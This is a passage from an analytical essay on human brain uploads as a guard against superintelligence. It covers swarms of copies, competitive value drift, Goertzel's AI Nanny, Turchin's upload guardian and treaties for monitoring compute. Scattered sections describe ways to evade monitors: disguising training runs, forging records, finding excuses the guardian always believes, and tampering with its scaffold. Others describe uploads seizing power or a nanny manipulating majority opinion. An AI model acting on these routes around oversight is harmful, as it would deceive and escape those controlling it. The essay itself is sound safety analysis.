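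But a good swarm would need several originals, because copies of one person share the same blind spots. Resetting would keep each person's copies loyal to that person's aims, but it wouldn't make the different originals agree. *The Age of Em* predicts that copies of one person, which it calls a clan, would trust one another more than people now trust their families or identical twins. It also predicts that nepotism within clans would be a more serious problem than family nepotism is today, and that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities. A swarm with 100 copies each of 100 people could therefore end up as 100 tightly united factions that still needed votes and contracts to deal with one another.

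Even copies of one person could come into conflict. A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that if every upload put the individual first, they would share that value but still make a poor superorganism. Two copies of a married man might both want to go home to the same wife. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also thought an upload with a million copies would try hard to be different from the rest, including in its values. He said identical twins likewise differ more if they live together than if they grow up apart, but he cited no study.

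### How copying would lower wages

A swarm that sold its work, or competed with companies that did, would face the economic pressure that Hanson described in 1994. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer, who agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If wages are well above this minimum, the copy could borrow the money for its own hardware and pay it back. She keeps agreeing to new copies, which add to the supply of lawyers, until wages fall to her minimum.

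A few such uploads would be enough to displace many workers across a whole profession. Many of the existing lawyers would lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of practicing lawyers would be copies of one woman.

The population changes even if nobody's values do, because the people willing to work for the least multiply fastest. Hanson expected investors to speed this up by looking for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. *The Age of Em* estimates that by the time 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and there were 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

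He doesn't think this would make the uploads miserable. They would work perhaps 12 hours a day, but they could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings and need never be hungry or ill. He also thinks that uploads who made copies just because they liked having them would become more numerous for a while, but eventually lose out to lineages that invested more carefully.

Bostrom took a darker view in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. Salamon describes it as concerning a world where people can engineer job skills separately from the other parts of a mind that usually come with them. Shulman lists happiness, conscious experience and humour among the things competition could then remove.

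Kaj Sotala makes a similar argument in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). He thinks human nature survives partly because people can't do certain things, and that competition would erode it once they could. One of his examples comes from Bostrom, who imagined people learning to hand over all their thinking to external programs that weren't conscious.

How much would be lost depends partly on whether the traits people value also make them better workers. Friendship, for example, might help hold a team together. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of study notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, leaves open whether uploads would be happy working all the time, and asks whether happiness helps people work harder.

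*The Age of Em* can portray uploads as recognisably human because it assumes that people will be able to make only a limited set of useful changes to a brain. Bostrom's worry depends on people being able to take minds apart. Hanson accepted in 1994 that the era of uploads might end when people learned to modify brains substantially, so he and Bostrom may disagree mostly about how long that would take.

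### How fast a small advantage would spread

Suppose that a population has room for 10,000 uploads, and that one of them has changed in a way that makes it 5% better at earning the resources for new copies. Perhaps it has stopped wanting friends. If p is the share of uploads with the change, the ratio of changed to unchanged uploads grows by a factor of 1.05 in each round of copying:

pₙ / (1 − pₙ) = 1.05ⁿ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

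| Rounds of copying | Changed uploads out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 100 | 130 |
| 150 | 1,310 |
| 200 | 6,336 |
| 250 | 9,520 |
| 300 | 9,956 |

Hardly anyone would notice the change during the first 100 rounds. With one round a week, the changed uploads would become the majority after 189 rounds, or about three and a half years, and reach 99% after 283 rounds, or about five and a half years. In humans, 189 generations of 25 years each would take over 4,700 years. A single changed upload could die out by chance early on, but this would be less likely if operators were looking for productive copies.

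The change could spread much faster if wages had already fallen to the cost of hardware. Say an ordinary upload earns $100 a day and spends all of it on hardware, while a changed one earns $105. The changed uploads can pay up to $105, and once they bid the price above $100, the ordinary ones can no longer afford to run. Fourteen doublings would be enough to replace all 10,000. Shulman expects competition this intense to push groups into adopting changes that raise productivity, even at some risk of insanity or altered values.

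Resetting uploads would stop a change from spreading within a single swarm, because a change can spread only if someone copies the changed upload. It would not stop changes in other groups, so a swarm that controlled its own copying perfectly could still lose its customers and hardware to a rival that had accepted the change. *ems evolve* (2017) argues that worries about evolution apply only where control is so decentralised that a central government might be unable to enforce its rules.

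### Why uploads might build something less human

The most productive change might be to stop using uploads. Salamon says that whole brain emulation "is not a stable state", because if human researchers can design advanced AI, uploaded researchers can design it faster. She expects a world of uploads to lead either to that AI or to a lasting halt to research. She also says that copies of a single upload might take over by hacking or economic means, then use their power to invent such an AI. The move from uploads to AI would be the second transition that Bostrom worried about.

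Even *The Age of Em*, which is about a world run by uploads, roughly estimates that this era would last only a year or two. Uploads running at the book's typical speed, 1,000 times that of a human, would experience this as 1,000 to 2,000 years. *ems evolve* also calls the scenario unstable, because intelligence stranger than a human's would probably change it.

The book assumes that when uploads arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability. This already looks wrong. AI agents now do some research far more cheaply than uploads could, so a swarm would probably have the option of using minds less human than uploads from the start.

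*Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes on Bostrom's book, gives his reasons for thinking a second transition might be gentler than going straight to AI. Uploads would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them, which would probably make it easier to control. The group that led in uploading might also have a long enough lead to develop AI without much interference from rivals.

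But a world that makes two dangerous transitions has to survive both. If the first carries a risk e of catastrophe and the second a risk s, the total risk is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − s)

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk and that the arrival of uploads carries a 10% risk. Developing uploads first would then be safer only if the second transition, to AI, carried a risk below about 22%. Bostrom thought uploads would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that their effect on the total risk was unclear. He also thought a slower transition could leave several powers competing, which would make it harder for any of them to hold back.

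Salamon is somewhat more hopeful. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Uploads would speed up along with computers, so from their point of view computers would stop getting faster, and they could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. This would give careful uploads more time to think, but it wouldn't stop less careful ones from going ahead.

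A reader of the 2025 proposal to upload people by imitation described the commercial temptation to build minds that aren't uploads. The reader asked which of two companies would win: one that uses only uploads, or one that is willing to build minds from the ground up. The second company's minds could hold a million items in working memory, while a person can hold about seven. They could also split into several versions and rejoin, and do advanced mathematics by intuition.

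The proposal described several ways the first company could survive. Regulators could put the second one out of business. Uploads might learn to improve themselves and perform almost as well as custom minds, and then a modest early lead could let careful companies keep most of the resources. Uploads might also become intelligent enough to coordinate while companies lost much of their power, or a small team of early uploads might take some decisive action. The author thought the uploads could work out the details.

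The early lead would help only if the loss of performance was close to zero. If the second company began with 1% of the market and had a 5% advantage in each round, it would reach half the market after about 94 rounds, by the formula above, or about 462 rounds with a 1% advantage. The other answers require someone to have power over the second company, and the author doesn't explain how anyone would get that power.

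Members of the swarm might also decide to build a successor themselves. Resetting wouldn't prevent this if the original person thought it was a good idea. Turchin and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", a danger that arises when many people share a goal but don't coordinate, so that one of them may act on their own judgement. If each of 10,000 members had an independent one-in-10,000 chance each year of building a successor, the chance that at least one would do so within the year would be

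1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Fresh copies of one person would be far from independent. They would probably all refuse to build a successor, but an argument that persuaded one might persuade them all. Members with long and separate careers would be more independent, so the swarm would have to make sure that no member could build one alone.

### What it would take to hold the line

Shulman thinks that uploads could enforce the rules. A government could staff its police with copies of an upload, all started from the same tested state, and replace them after short shifts. There might be one police copy for each of the other residents. These police could restrict experiments on uploads, limit copying or enforce a democratic constitution, but they could also maintain a permanent tyranny.

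For this to keep uploads human, the copied officer would have to be honest, and lawmakers would have to define which changes to a mind went too far. A treatment for loneliness might alter the same setting as a change that removed the need for friends. Policing would also take up about 5% of all hardware with one officer for every 20 workers, roughly the handicap in the copying example, and half with one officer for every worker. A country that policed itself this closely would fall behind any rival that didn't, unless the same rules applied to both.

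A singleton would solve that problem, because its rules would apply everywhere. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, and that uploads would probably try to create one to escape competition. They would have to do so before colonists spread through space beyond reach. A singleton would lower the risk that competition would eliminate human values, but raise the risk that someone with objectionable values would rule permanently.

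This solution assumes that the winners would still be human in character when they took control. To win, they might first have to survive years of the competition they wanted to end, and the least human group could have the best chance. A singleton would also have to keep its values from changing. *ems evolve* notes that even a single ruling AI would have to resolve the tension between evolution and our wish to preserve our values. If a swarm never updated its template, it would preserve the original person's mistakes along with their virtues, but updating the template would again expose the swarm to drift.

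Shulman recommends starting earlier, by carefully choosing, testing and cultivating the first people to be copied. He hopes the resulting superorganisms and singleton would then have values closer to human ones. Who is copied first could matter a great deal. Hanson thought that if hardware was cheap enough when uploading began, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job, because they would have more experience and a proven record.

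But this works only if careful people control the first scans and can keep others from copying someone else. Investors would also look for candidates, and would prefer capable people willing to accept hard or short lives on low pay. Someone chosen for judgement and restraint might well refuse those terms, which would leave more hardware for copies of someone who accepted them.

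## How one upload would stop others from building superintelligence

A swarm of uploads can stay human only if someone prevents less human rivals from replacing it. Under the guardian proposal, a single upload would have this as its only job. Goertzel described the job first, but he wanted a machine to do it.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel's nanny is a general AI about as far above people as people are above apes. It watches the world through surveillance systems, both online and in physical places. It controls a huge number of robots and has links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. Its programmers give it fixed goals:

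- Prevent any technology that would stop it from doing its other work.
- Help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- Leave its own goals alone, and don't raise its own intelligence quickly.
- Listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals.
- Hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

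He argued that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He thought that a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably brought about a good future, and that it would give people time to work on that harder problem.

The planned end is the least firm part of the design. Goertzel admitted that the figure of 200 years was arbitrary. If people still had no solution by then, they could restart the nanny for another couple of centuries. He conceded that if they found one after 20 years, they would have to wait out the other 180, although an order to hand over "within" 200 years seems to allow an earlier date. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that holds off superintelligence forever.

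The main objection is that a nanny so far above people is itself a superintelligence, so its builders would have to solve nearly all the problems of controlling any strong AI. Turchin credits this objection to Bensinger, while Turchin and colleagues credit it to Muehlhauser and Salamon. The builders would have to give the nanny goals that match their intentions, make it keep those goals, and make it accept correction from people it could easily outwit. A clever enough nanny could, for example, satisfy the rule about majorities by changing what the majority thinks.

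Goertzel agreed that nobody could specify the nanny's goals precisely. He relied on one of those goals, being open to correction, but admitted that the nanny could misread that one too. He answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny had started.

### A guardian no cleverer than a person

Turchin found Bensinger's explanation thin but accepted the conclusion, and decided that the guardian should not be superintelligent. He listed five things that people don't know how to do: build such an AI, give it human values, control even a mild superintelligence, stop it from improving itself, and get the world to cooperate without an all-out war. Using a human upload helps with values, control and self-improvement. It doesn't help get the world to cooperate without a war, and people would have to learn how to make an upload instead of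 how to build the AI.

The builders would also give up written goals as a way to limit the guardian. An upload would be limited only by its character, its promises and the software around it. It could sincerely agree to step down in 200 years and then change its mind. Turchin presents the guardian as temporary but gives no date for it to step down.

Turchin and colleagues later placed the upload on a scale of four possible nannies. The first and simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence, which only enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large AI that draws its power from stored data, and they suggest an upload as "AI king" at this level. The third is a network of narrow AIs that act as police, and the fourth is Goertzel's superintelligence. So in their scheme, a system much simpler than an upload could do part of the job.

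### The plan, step by step

Turchin thought his plan had clear steps and no obviously intractable difficulties. It begins with one exceptional volunteer, whom the project would educate in science, moral philosophy and many other subjects. The volunteer would need to be selfless and comfortable with having many copies that operators often restart. They would agree to die by euthanasia so that technicians could scan the brain as soon as possible. Turchin compared this to the risks astronauts took, and offered immortality, some global power and eternal fame "(or hate)" in return. The training would be possible now, but he knew of nobody suitable.

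The scan is the least developed step. A method of preserving brains with chemicals and cold won a prize in 2018, and Turchin considered it a first step, but nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain. If the first emulations are generic, as Schons expects, they will not be copies of the chosen volunteer.

The builders would then test the upload, and Turchin warns the volunteer that they might decide not to use it. Rejecting it would be very hard, because the volunteer would be dead, there might be no other candidate, and rivals could be close to finishing an AI. Under that much pressure, the builders might well persuade themselves to accept a doubtful result, especially when no agreed tests exist. Preparing several volunteers would ease the pressure, but all of them would have to die before anyone knew which upload was best.

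The scaffold of narrow AI would steady the upload's mood, block unauthorised access and copying, and connect the upload to databases and specialised AI tools. Ordinary software can already control access and search databases. Steadying the upload's mood would be harder, because the software would have to recognise the mood in the activity of billions of neurons. Turchin also wants to seal the upload's contents after testing so that nobody can reverse-engineer them. Sealing them is hard to reconcile with recording the upload's thoughts, which requires somebody to be able to read them.

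Many fast copies of the same person would then do every task. Present hardware would limit them to about five times human speed. Turchin expected the first uploads to need the biggest supercomputers, which would rule out using them widely, yet he wants the guardian to be the operating system for most computers. This seems workable only if small programs on ordinary machines report to copies in large data centres, in which case the small programs would do most of the watching.

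Turchin hoped that market forces would get those programs onto the machines. A company could sell cheap, safe "robotic brains" based on an upload, which would put the guardian almost everywhere and leave people with little reason to build other AIs. This plan is less plausible now because AI agents are much cheaper to run than an upload would be, so governments would have to require the guardian's software by law. Cameras, phone records and programs for searching them all exist, but many companies and states own them, and nobody has joined them into one worldwide system.

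Turchin says little about the last step, enforcement. Turchin and colleagues compare a global AI authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. When inspections fail, countries turn to sanctions, as with Iran and North Korea, or to military force, as in Iraq. Turchin and colleagues think that controlling AI would take much tighter and faster measures, possibly including cyber or even nuclear weapons.

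### How much the copies could watch

Suppose the guardian stations ten copies at each of 1,000 large computing sites. These 10,000 copies would need 200 million GPUs on Schons's estimate. Turchin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there were thousands of large data centres, supercomputers, scientific centres and internet hubs, so 1,000 sites would leave many out.

Closer monitoring would take far more hardware. Shulman considers one police copy for each resident of a single state. The same ratio worldwide would require about eight billion copies and 160 trillion GPUs.

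Ten thousand copies could not even read what one big project writes. The AI agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, following them in real time would take

(130 billion × 0.75) / (88 × 60 × 250) ≈ 74,000 readers

At five times human speed, it would still take about 15,000 copies, which is more than the whole guardian.

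Software would have to choose what the copies look at. Suppose it monitors two billion computers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them each day. That makes two million false alarms a day, or 200 for each of 10,000 copies. At five times human speed, a copy has 120 hours of its own time in a day, so it could spend 36 minutes on each alarm if it never rested.

This workload seems manageable, but almost all of it would be spent on false alarms. If 20 of the day's alarms were real, a copy would work for an average of 500 days, or nearly seven years of its own time, before it met a real case. People doing such work stop paying attention. Regularly replacing each copy with a fresh one would reduce the boredom, but the copies still couldn't catch a project that the software never flags.

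### What watching chips would catch

Large clusters of AI chips are much easier to monitor than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which countries would declare their clusters and accept continuous checks on how they use them. Inspectors could measure each site's power use, heat and network traffic, and use mechanisms inside the chips, some added after manufacture. A council could remotely disable chips whose use nobody could verify. Another option is to limit the numerical precision of the chips' arithmetic, which helps distinguish AI work from other computing. The treaty's technical body would also have to develop better monitoring methods, so some of the tools are not ready yet.

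Guarding the buildings would be fairly simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of fences and gates as highly feasible within two years, citing the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. Cameras inside would show whether anyone was removing, adding or altering chips. Some other checks become difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

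Undeclared sites are harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections for hidden rooms, satellite images (including infrared ones, which show heat) and suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. But if people could train a dangerous AI across thousands of consumer devices, monitoring AI chips would no longer be enough. Methods that rely on people might still work, because such a large network would probably involve many accomplices.

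The upload's task gets harder as training needs fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips to train today and better methods halve this number every year. Training would take about 12,500 chips after three years, 3,100 after five and 98 after ten. A site with 100,000 chips is easier to find because it uses as much electricity as a city, while 98 chips would fit in a few cabinets.

Small gaps in the records would also start to matter. If an authority lost track of one in 1,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would be missing about 20,000. In this example, that is too few for a dangerous AI today but more than enough three years later.

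Watching chips also misses someone who steals a finished model and runs it on permitted hardware, or a researcher who works out a better method on paper. To catch them, the guardian would have to watch people, which would again require Shulman's billions of copies.

None of the methods in these proposals needs an upload, since ordinary inspectors could watch the gates and read the meters. An upload could add quick judgement in doubtful cases from someone whose loyalties the authority knew. This would help if an international committee took weeks to decide whether a strange pattern of power use meant anything, but it is a much smaller role than ruling the world.

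### Too weak to win or too strong to trust

When people asked how an AI nanny would notice a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel told them to imagine a friendly and highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. This answer doesn't work for a human-level guardian, because it would be no smarter than the people it supervised, and some of them would have advanced AI. Builders could use that AI to disguise a training run as weather forecasting, forge the records and work out what to tell the inspector.

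Let g be the guardian's ability, b the ability of the builders together with their AI, and h the highest level at which the upload is still the familiar person that its testers approved. The plan needs

b < g ≤ h

The guardian must be more capable than the builders to beat them reliably, but if it becomes too capable, people no longer know what they have put in charge. Once the builders' capability reaches that upper limit, no guardian can meet both conditions. Better AI keeps making the builders more capable, but nothing in the plan raises the limit. Turchin and colleagues hoped for a "Goldilocks' path" on which a nanny would be strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. A human upload can no longer follow this path when builders get AI that is clearly better than people at deception and planning.

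The inequality leaves out advantages other than intelligence. Police often catch criminals who are cleverer than they are, because the police have numbers, weapons and the law on their side, and a criminal has to avoid mistakes every day. A guardian that could cut off a laboratory's electricity would only need to notice the laboratory in time.

The upload would have to catch almost every serious attempt to build superintelligence. If it has a chance q of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of catching all n is qⁿ. If q is 99%, it has only a 37% chance of catching all of 100 attempts. Raising that to 95% would require a q of about 99.95%. Some missed projects would fail anyway or be discovered later, though a successful one might soon be able to hide itself.

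### Three ways around the problem

The guardian could act first, while b is still low. Turchin wants the upload to be the first and only AI. Turchin and colleagues cite Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI could gain a decisive advantage without improving itself, if it were good enough at designing weapons or planning campaigns. They also use Dewey's distinction between proactive AIs, which prevent others from being built, by pre-emptive war if necessary, and reactive AIs, which let others develop and only limit the danger. A human-level guardian would have to be proactive, because it could not restrain a superintelligence that already existed.

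Nearly every forecast puts uploads well after superhuman AI, so an upload would probably come too late to stop others from building it. Acting first could also provoke rivals. Turchin and colleagues cite the strategist Herman Kahn's point that merely building a doomsday bomb could provoke others more than a nuclear attack would, and they think the same is true of an AI built to attack its rivals. Even after an early victory, the guardian would need a failure risk of no more than about 0.05% a year to have a 90% chance of surviving Goertzel's 200 years.

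The upload could also increase its power by using narrow AI, meaning programs that are superhuman at one kind of task. Turchin imagines giving a detailed model of the world to a program like AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go, to search for small actions with large effects. He accepts that the world is too uncertain for long plans and suggests planning one step at a time.

This could help a lot with detection, and it would leave the upload's mind unchanged. But the upload would often have to act on advice it couldn't check. If a program reported a hidden cluster under a foreign factory, the upload would have to either trust it or ignore it. Turchin and colleagues also cite the writer Gwern's argument that AI tools tend to turn into agents, because agents are more efficient. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are general ones, so a guardian that used only narrow tools might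 be less well equipped than the laboratories it was policing. If its tools were strong enough to stop those laboratories, a committee of ordinary people could use them too.

The third way is to rely on a state. A superpower has nuclear weapons, secret information and a lot of money. According to Turchin and colleagues, it could build the guardian in a secret project or seize the work of a private company. With an army behind it, the upload could use force instead of having to outwit people within the army's reach.

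I find this the most convincing of the three, but only inside the state's own borders, where it can already close a laboratory without an upload. Stopping another nuclear power is far more dangerous. Turchin and colleagues mention that narrow AI might find a way to strike first with a high probability of no retaliation. Even a 95% probability would still leave a one-in-20 chance of nuclear retaliation, and nobody could test the estimate beforehand. They also suggest that most countries might unite peacefully and use force only against the rest, which would work best if no major power refused.

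A state that supplied the upload's power would also expect to command it. The upload would then be a government official, and the government's intentions would matter more than the upload's own good character. Turchin considered his nearer-term alternative, an AI-assisted secret service, less moral than an upload because he expected the service to gain control through illegal covert operations.

### The same person at every site

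Ten copies guarding a site may be little better than one. Suppose a trick has a 10% chance of fooling any given inspector. Ten fresh copies of one person would all fall for it nearly 10% of the time, compared with one time in ten billion for ten inspectors who judged independently. A trick that fooled all ten copies would probably also work at the other 999 sites.

Turchin points out that people have their own version of adversarial examples, the inputs designed to fool neural networks, citing optical illusions. A more serious weakness would be a type of excuse that the guardian always believes. People trying to build superintelligence could look for one in the guardian's past decisions. If they stole a copy of the guardian, the saved states that make an upload easy to test would also let them try thousands of excuses on it, restarting it after each failure.

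The upload's size gives some protection against theft. Sending 10¹⁵ bytes, Turchin's estimate for one upload, over a line that carries 100 gigabits per second would take about 22 hours, and guards should notice that much traffic leaving a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of jointly monitoring network traffic at data centres to make it harder to move AI models out improperly. But every site would hold a complete copy of the upload. If each of 1,000 sites had a one-in-10,000 chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft within five years would be about 39%.

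Tampering with the upload may be a bigger danger than stealing it, because the design includes a way to tamper. Whoever controls the scaffold can decide what counts as useful behaviour. They could make the upload a little angrier at one country's laboratories, and it might think the anger was its own.

Goertzel addressed a similar worry, that developers might secretly make the nanny obey only them. He replied that anyone who suspected this would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password, so the developers had a good reason not to do it. His more useful recommendation was an open, international and democratic project. In Turchin's design, however, everyone would know the controls existed, and the struggle would be over who held them.

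### What power might do to the guardian

Critics asked Goertzel why the nanny wouldn't make itself a dictator. He replied that they shouldn't think of it as human, because "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. This is a reasonable defence of a machine, but it counts against using a human upload as the guardian. Turchin accepts that people tend to abuse power and become hungry for it, and relies on the scaffold to correct the upload's bad behaviour. Neither cites studies of what power does to people.

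Evidence about how power affects people is hard to apply to the guardian. Experiments on power usually give volunteers a little authority over one another for an hour or so. Rulers are a closer comparison, but most wanted power and beat others to get it, so their behaviour may reflect who they were before they ruled. Some rulers do step down voluntarily, as George Washington did after two terms as president. But he was 65 and had an estate to go home to, whereas the guardian would not age and would have nowhere to go. At five times human speed, it would also experience 200 years in office as 1,000.

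The best protection would be to restart the guardian often from a state saved before it had any power. No copy would then rule for more than a few weeks, so power would have little time to change it. This is an advantage over a human ruler, who cannot be restarted.

Restarts would not help if the harm came at once, when a fresh copy woke up and learned what it could do. Testers could look for this by convincing a copy that it already ruled the world and seeing how it behaved, though a suspicious copy might behave well until it was sure its power was real. Restarts would also offer protection only if the guardian could not refuse them. The people in charge of them would then have power over the guardian, with no similar check on themselves.

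### The danger of a perfect candidate

Turchin warns that a volunteer who looks ideal could be a psychopath, since people are not ideal. He calls this a "winner curse", a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a skilled deceiver who passes every test, and the rest are honest people with ordinary faults. The chance that a passing candidate is a deceiver then rises as fewer honest people pass.

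| Honest candidates who pass | Share of those passing who are deceivers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

A stricter test increases the share of deceivers among those who pass, because it rejects more honest people but still passes the deceivers. The tests would therefore have to be good at catching lies rather than just demand perfection. If the test that passes one honest person in 1,000 also caught nine out of ten deceivers, the deceivers' share of those passing would fall from 50% to 9%.

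The rewards could undo this improvement, because an offer of immortality, global power and eternal fame is likely to attract the wrong people. If it raised the share of deceivers among applicants from one in 1,000 to one in 100, about half of those who passed the improved test would be deceivers.

It might be safer to consider only people who had not applied, judge them mainly on what they did before anyone knew about the job, and draw lots among everyone who met a moderate standard. The guardian would then probably be an honest person with some ordinary faults. All 10,000 copies would share those faults, which is a strong reason not to rely on one person.

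### A council of different minds

Turchin would prefer an "AI-council" of different minds to a single "AI-president", but he doesn't insist on this and soon adds that one person in many copies may be enough. A council answers most of the objections to a single mind. A trick that fools one member may not fool the others, and a thief would have to steal and study several uploads.

Suppose each upload has an independent 10% chance of turning out to be dangerous. With a single guardian, the risk is 10%. With a council of seven that decides by majority, at least four members would have to be dangerous, and the chance of this is only about 0.3%. If the council had to be unanimous to close a laboratory, however, one dangerous member could protect any project it liked, and the chance of having at least one is 52%.

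Shulman describes how such a group might work between two countries that distrust each other. Each country would supply copies of its own upload, and mixed teams would inspect both territories. The teams would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering, and every member would check their sensor readings. Any member could warn the outside world on its own. Messages would have to be short and public, so that nobody could hide a code in them. Regular restarts would erase any military secrets the inspectors had seen, which might persuade each country to let the other's inspectors in.

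This is a much better design than a single ruler, but the low risk of a bad majority depends on the members' faults being independent. If one committee chose all seven with the same test, it could end up with seven people who were good at passing the test. A council would also need several suitable volunteers, when Turchin couldn't name one, and would take longer to decide. It would do little to make the guardian stronger, because seven honest people could still lose to a laboratory whose AI was cleverer than all of them.

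## Who would choose, authorise and resist such systems

Even a council of honest uploads would need a body with the right to appoint it and give it power inside every country, and no such body exists. A government can authorise force on its own territory, but a company can't. The UN Security Council comes closest, because it can approve action against a state that threatens the peace. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they include the United States and China, home to most of the laboratories a guardian would have to police.

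### How far politics is from a mandate

The agreements that governments and companies reached in late 2026 are much weaker. In September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding" and that leaves the companies to police themselves. The first deadlines came in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, though an auditor hired by one company to check its own models has no authority over anyone else's. They also aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by the end of January 2027.

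The Paris Call of November 2026 has signatories in more countries, but the most important ones are missing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary joined the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. It counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The signatories promise common ways to evaluate advanced models and faster warnings about serious incidents, but they set no shared limits on risk. They also reject the idea behind a guardian fairly directly, writing that "no actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage all these risks alone.

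Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He was talking about AI companies, but a guardian would have far more power. The UN already has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence, but neither can order a laboratory to close.

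Guterres will find it hard to get even his framework. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists rejecting global governance as a theme of the American speech at that February summit. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two leading AI powers have since moved further apart.

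A disaster could change this quickly. But frightened governments would probably turn first to bans and inspections, which they already know how to run, and only later, if at all, to a guardian.

### How rival states might respond

Whoever runs a guardian project could gain lasting control. A rival state could respond by racing to build its own, sabotaging or attacking the project, or demanding a share.

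The most obvious response is to race, and the race might continue after the uploads arrived. If two countries each finished a guardian, each would have orders to stop the other country's AI programme. Shulman adds that a country with a large enough lead could disarm the others, so a country falling behind would have reason to act before that happened.

A simple model helps to compare sabotage with an attack. Let p be the chance that the project succeeds if nobody interferes, and let s be the share of what it values that the rival expects to keep afterwards. If an action stops the project with probability a and costs the rival c, its value compared with waiting is

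a × p × (1 − s) − c

The table is based on the assumption that sabotage works 30% of the time and makes the rival lose 2% of everything it values, while an attack works 80% of the time and makes it lose 30%. The rival is also assumed to expect to keep nothing if the project succeeds.

| Project's chance of success | Value of sabotage | Value of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +1% | −22% |
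| 50% | +13% | +10% |
| 90% | +25% | +42% |

With these invented figures, sabotage is the better choice at first, but an attack becomes better once the project's chance of success passes 56%. Many other values give the same shift, so the project would probably be in most danger just before it finished. States have used both methods against nuclear programmes. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in Iran, and Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981.

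Offering the rival a share would reduce the danger. If the rival were sure of keeping 90% of what it values, an attack would no longer be worthwhile even when the project had a 90% chance of success, and sabotage barely would be. But if the rival thought the builders were only 50% likely to keep their promise, and expected to keep nothing if they broke it, both would be worthwhile again.

The promise would be hard to believe, because nobody could enforce it against people who already had lasting control. A similar problem arose in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up the bombs first, and the talks failed. Rivals would have more reason to trust the promise of a share if they held part of the machinery from the start, such as some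 of the keys needed to run the upload.

### An open project or a secret one

Turchin's nearer-term alternative to an upload, an intelligence agency with AI tools, would work in secret. He thought its covert operations might include terrorism and false-flag attacks, which the agency would blame on someone else. He also imagined a secret military uploading programme whose first upload would be a terminally ill member of the armed forces. He cited brain-interface funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, as support, but that funding doesn't show that such a programme exists.

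An uploading project would be hard to keep secret for as long as the work seems likely to take. If each of 1,000 staff had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it in any year, the project would have about a 37% chance of staying secret for ten years. With 5,000 staff, the chance would be below 1%. Governments that signed the Paris Call have also promised safe channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks.

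If a secret project leaked, rivals would probably assume the worst about its progress and purpose. In the model, they would guess a high p and a low s, the conditions that favour an attack. An open project could let rivals see how far it had got and who would control the result, but it would also give them a schedule, a target and perhaps a design to copy. The builders could reduce these risks by publishing the guardian's powers, its controls and how they chose the volunteer, while keeping the upload under guard.

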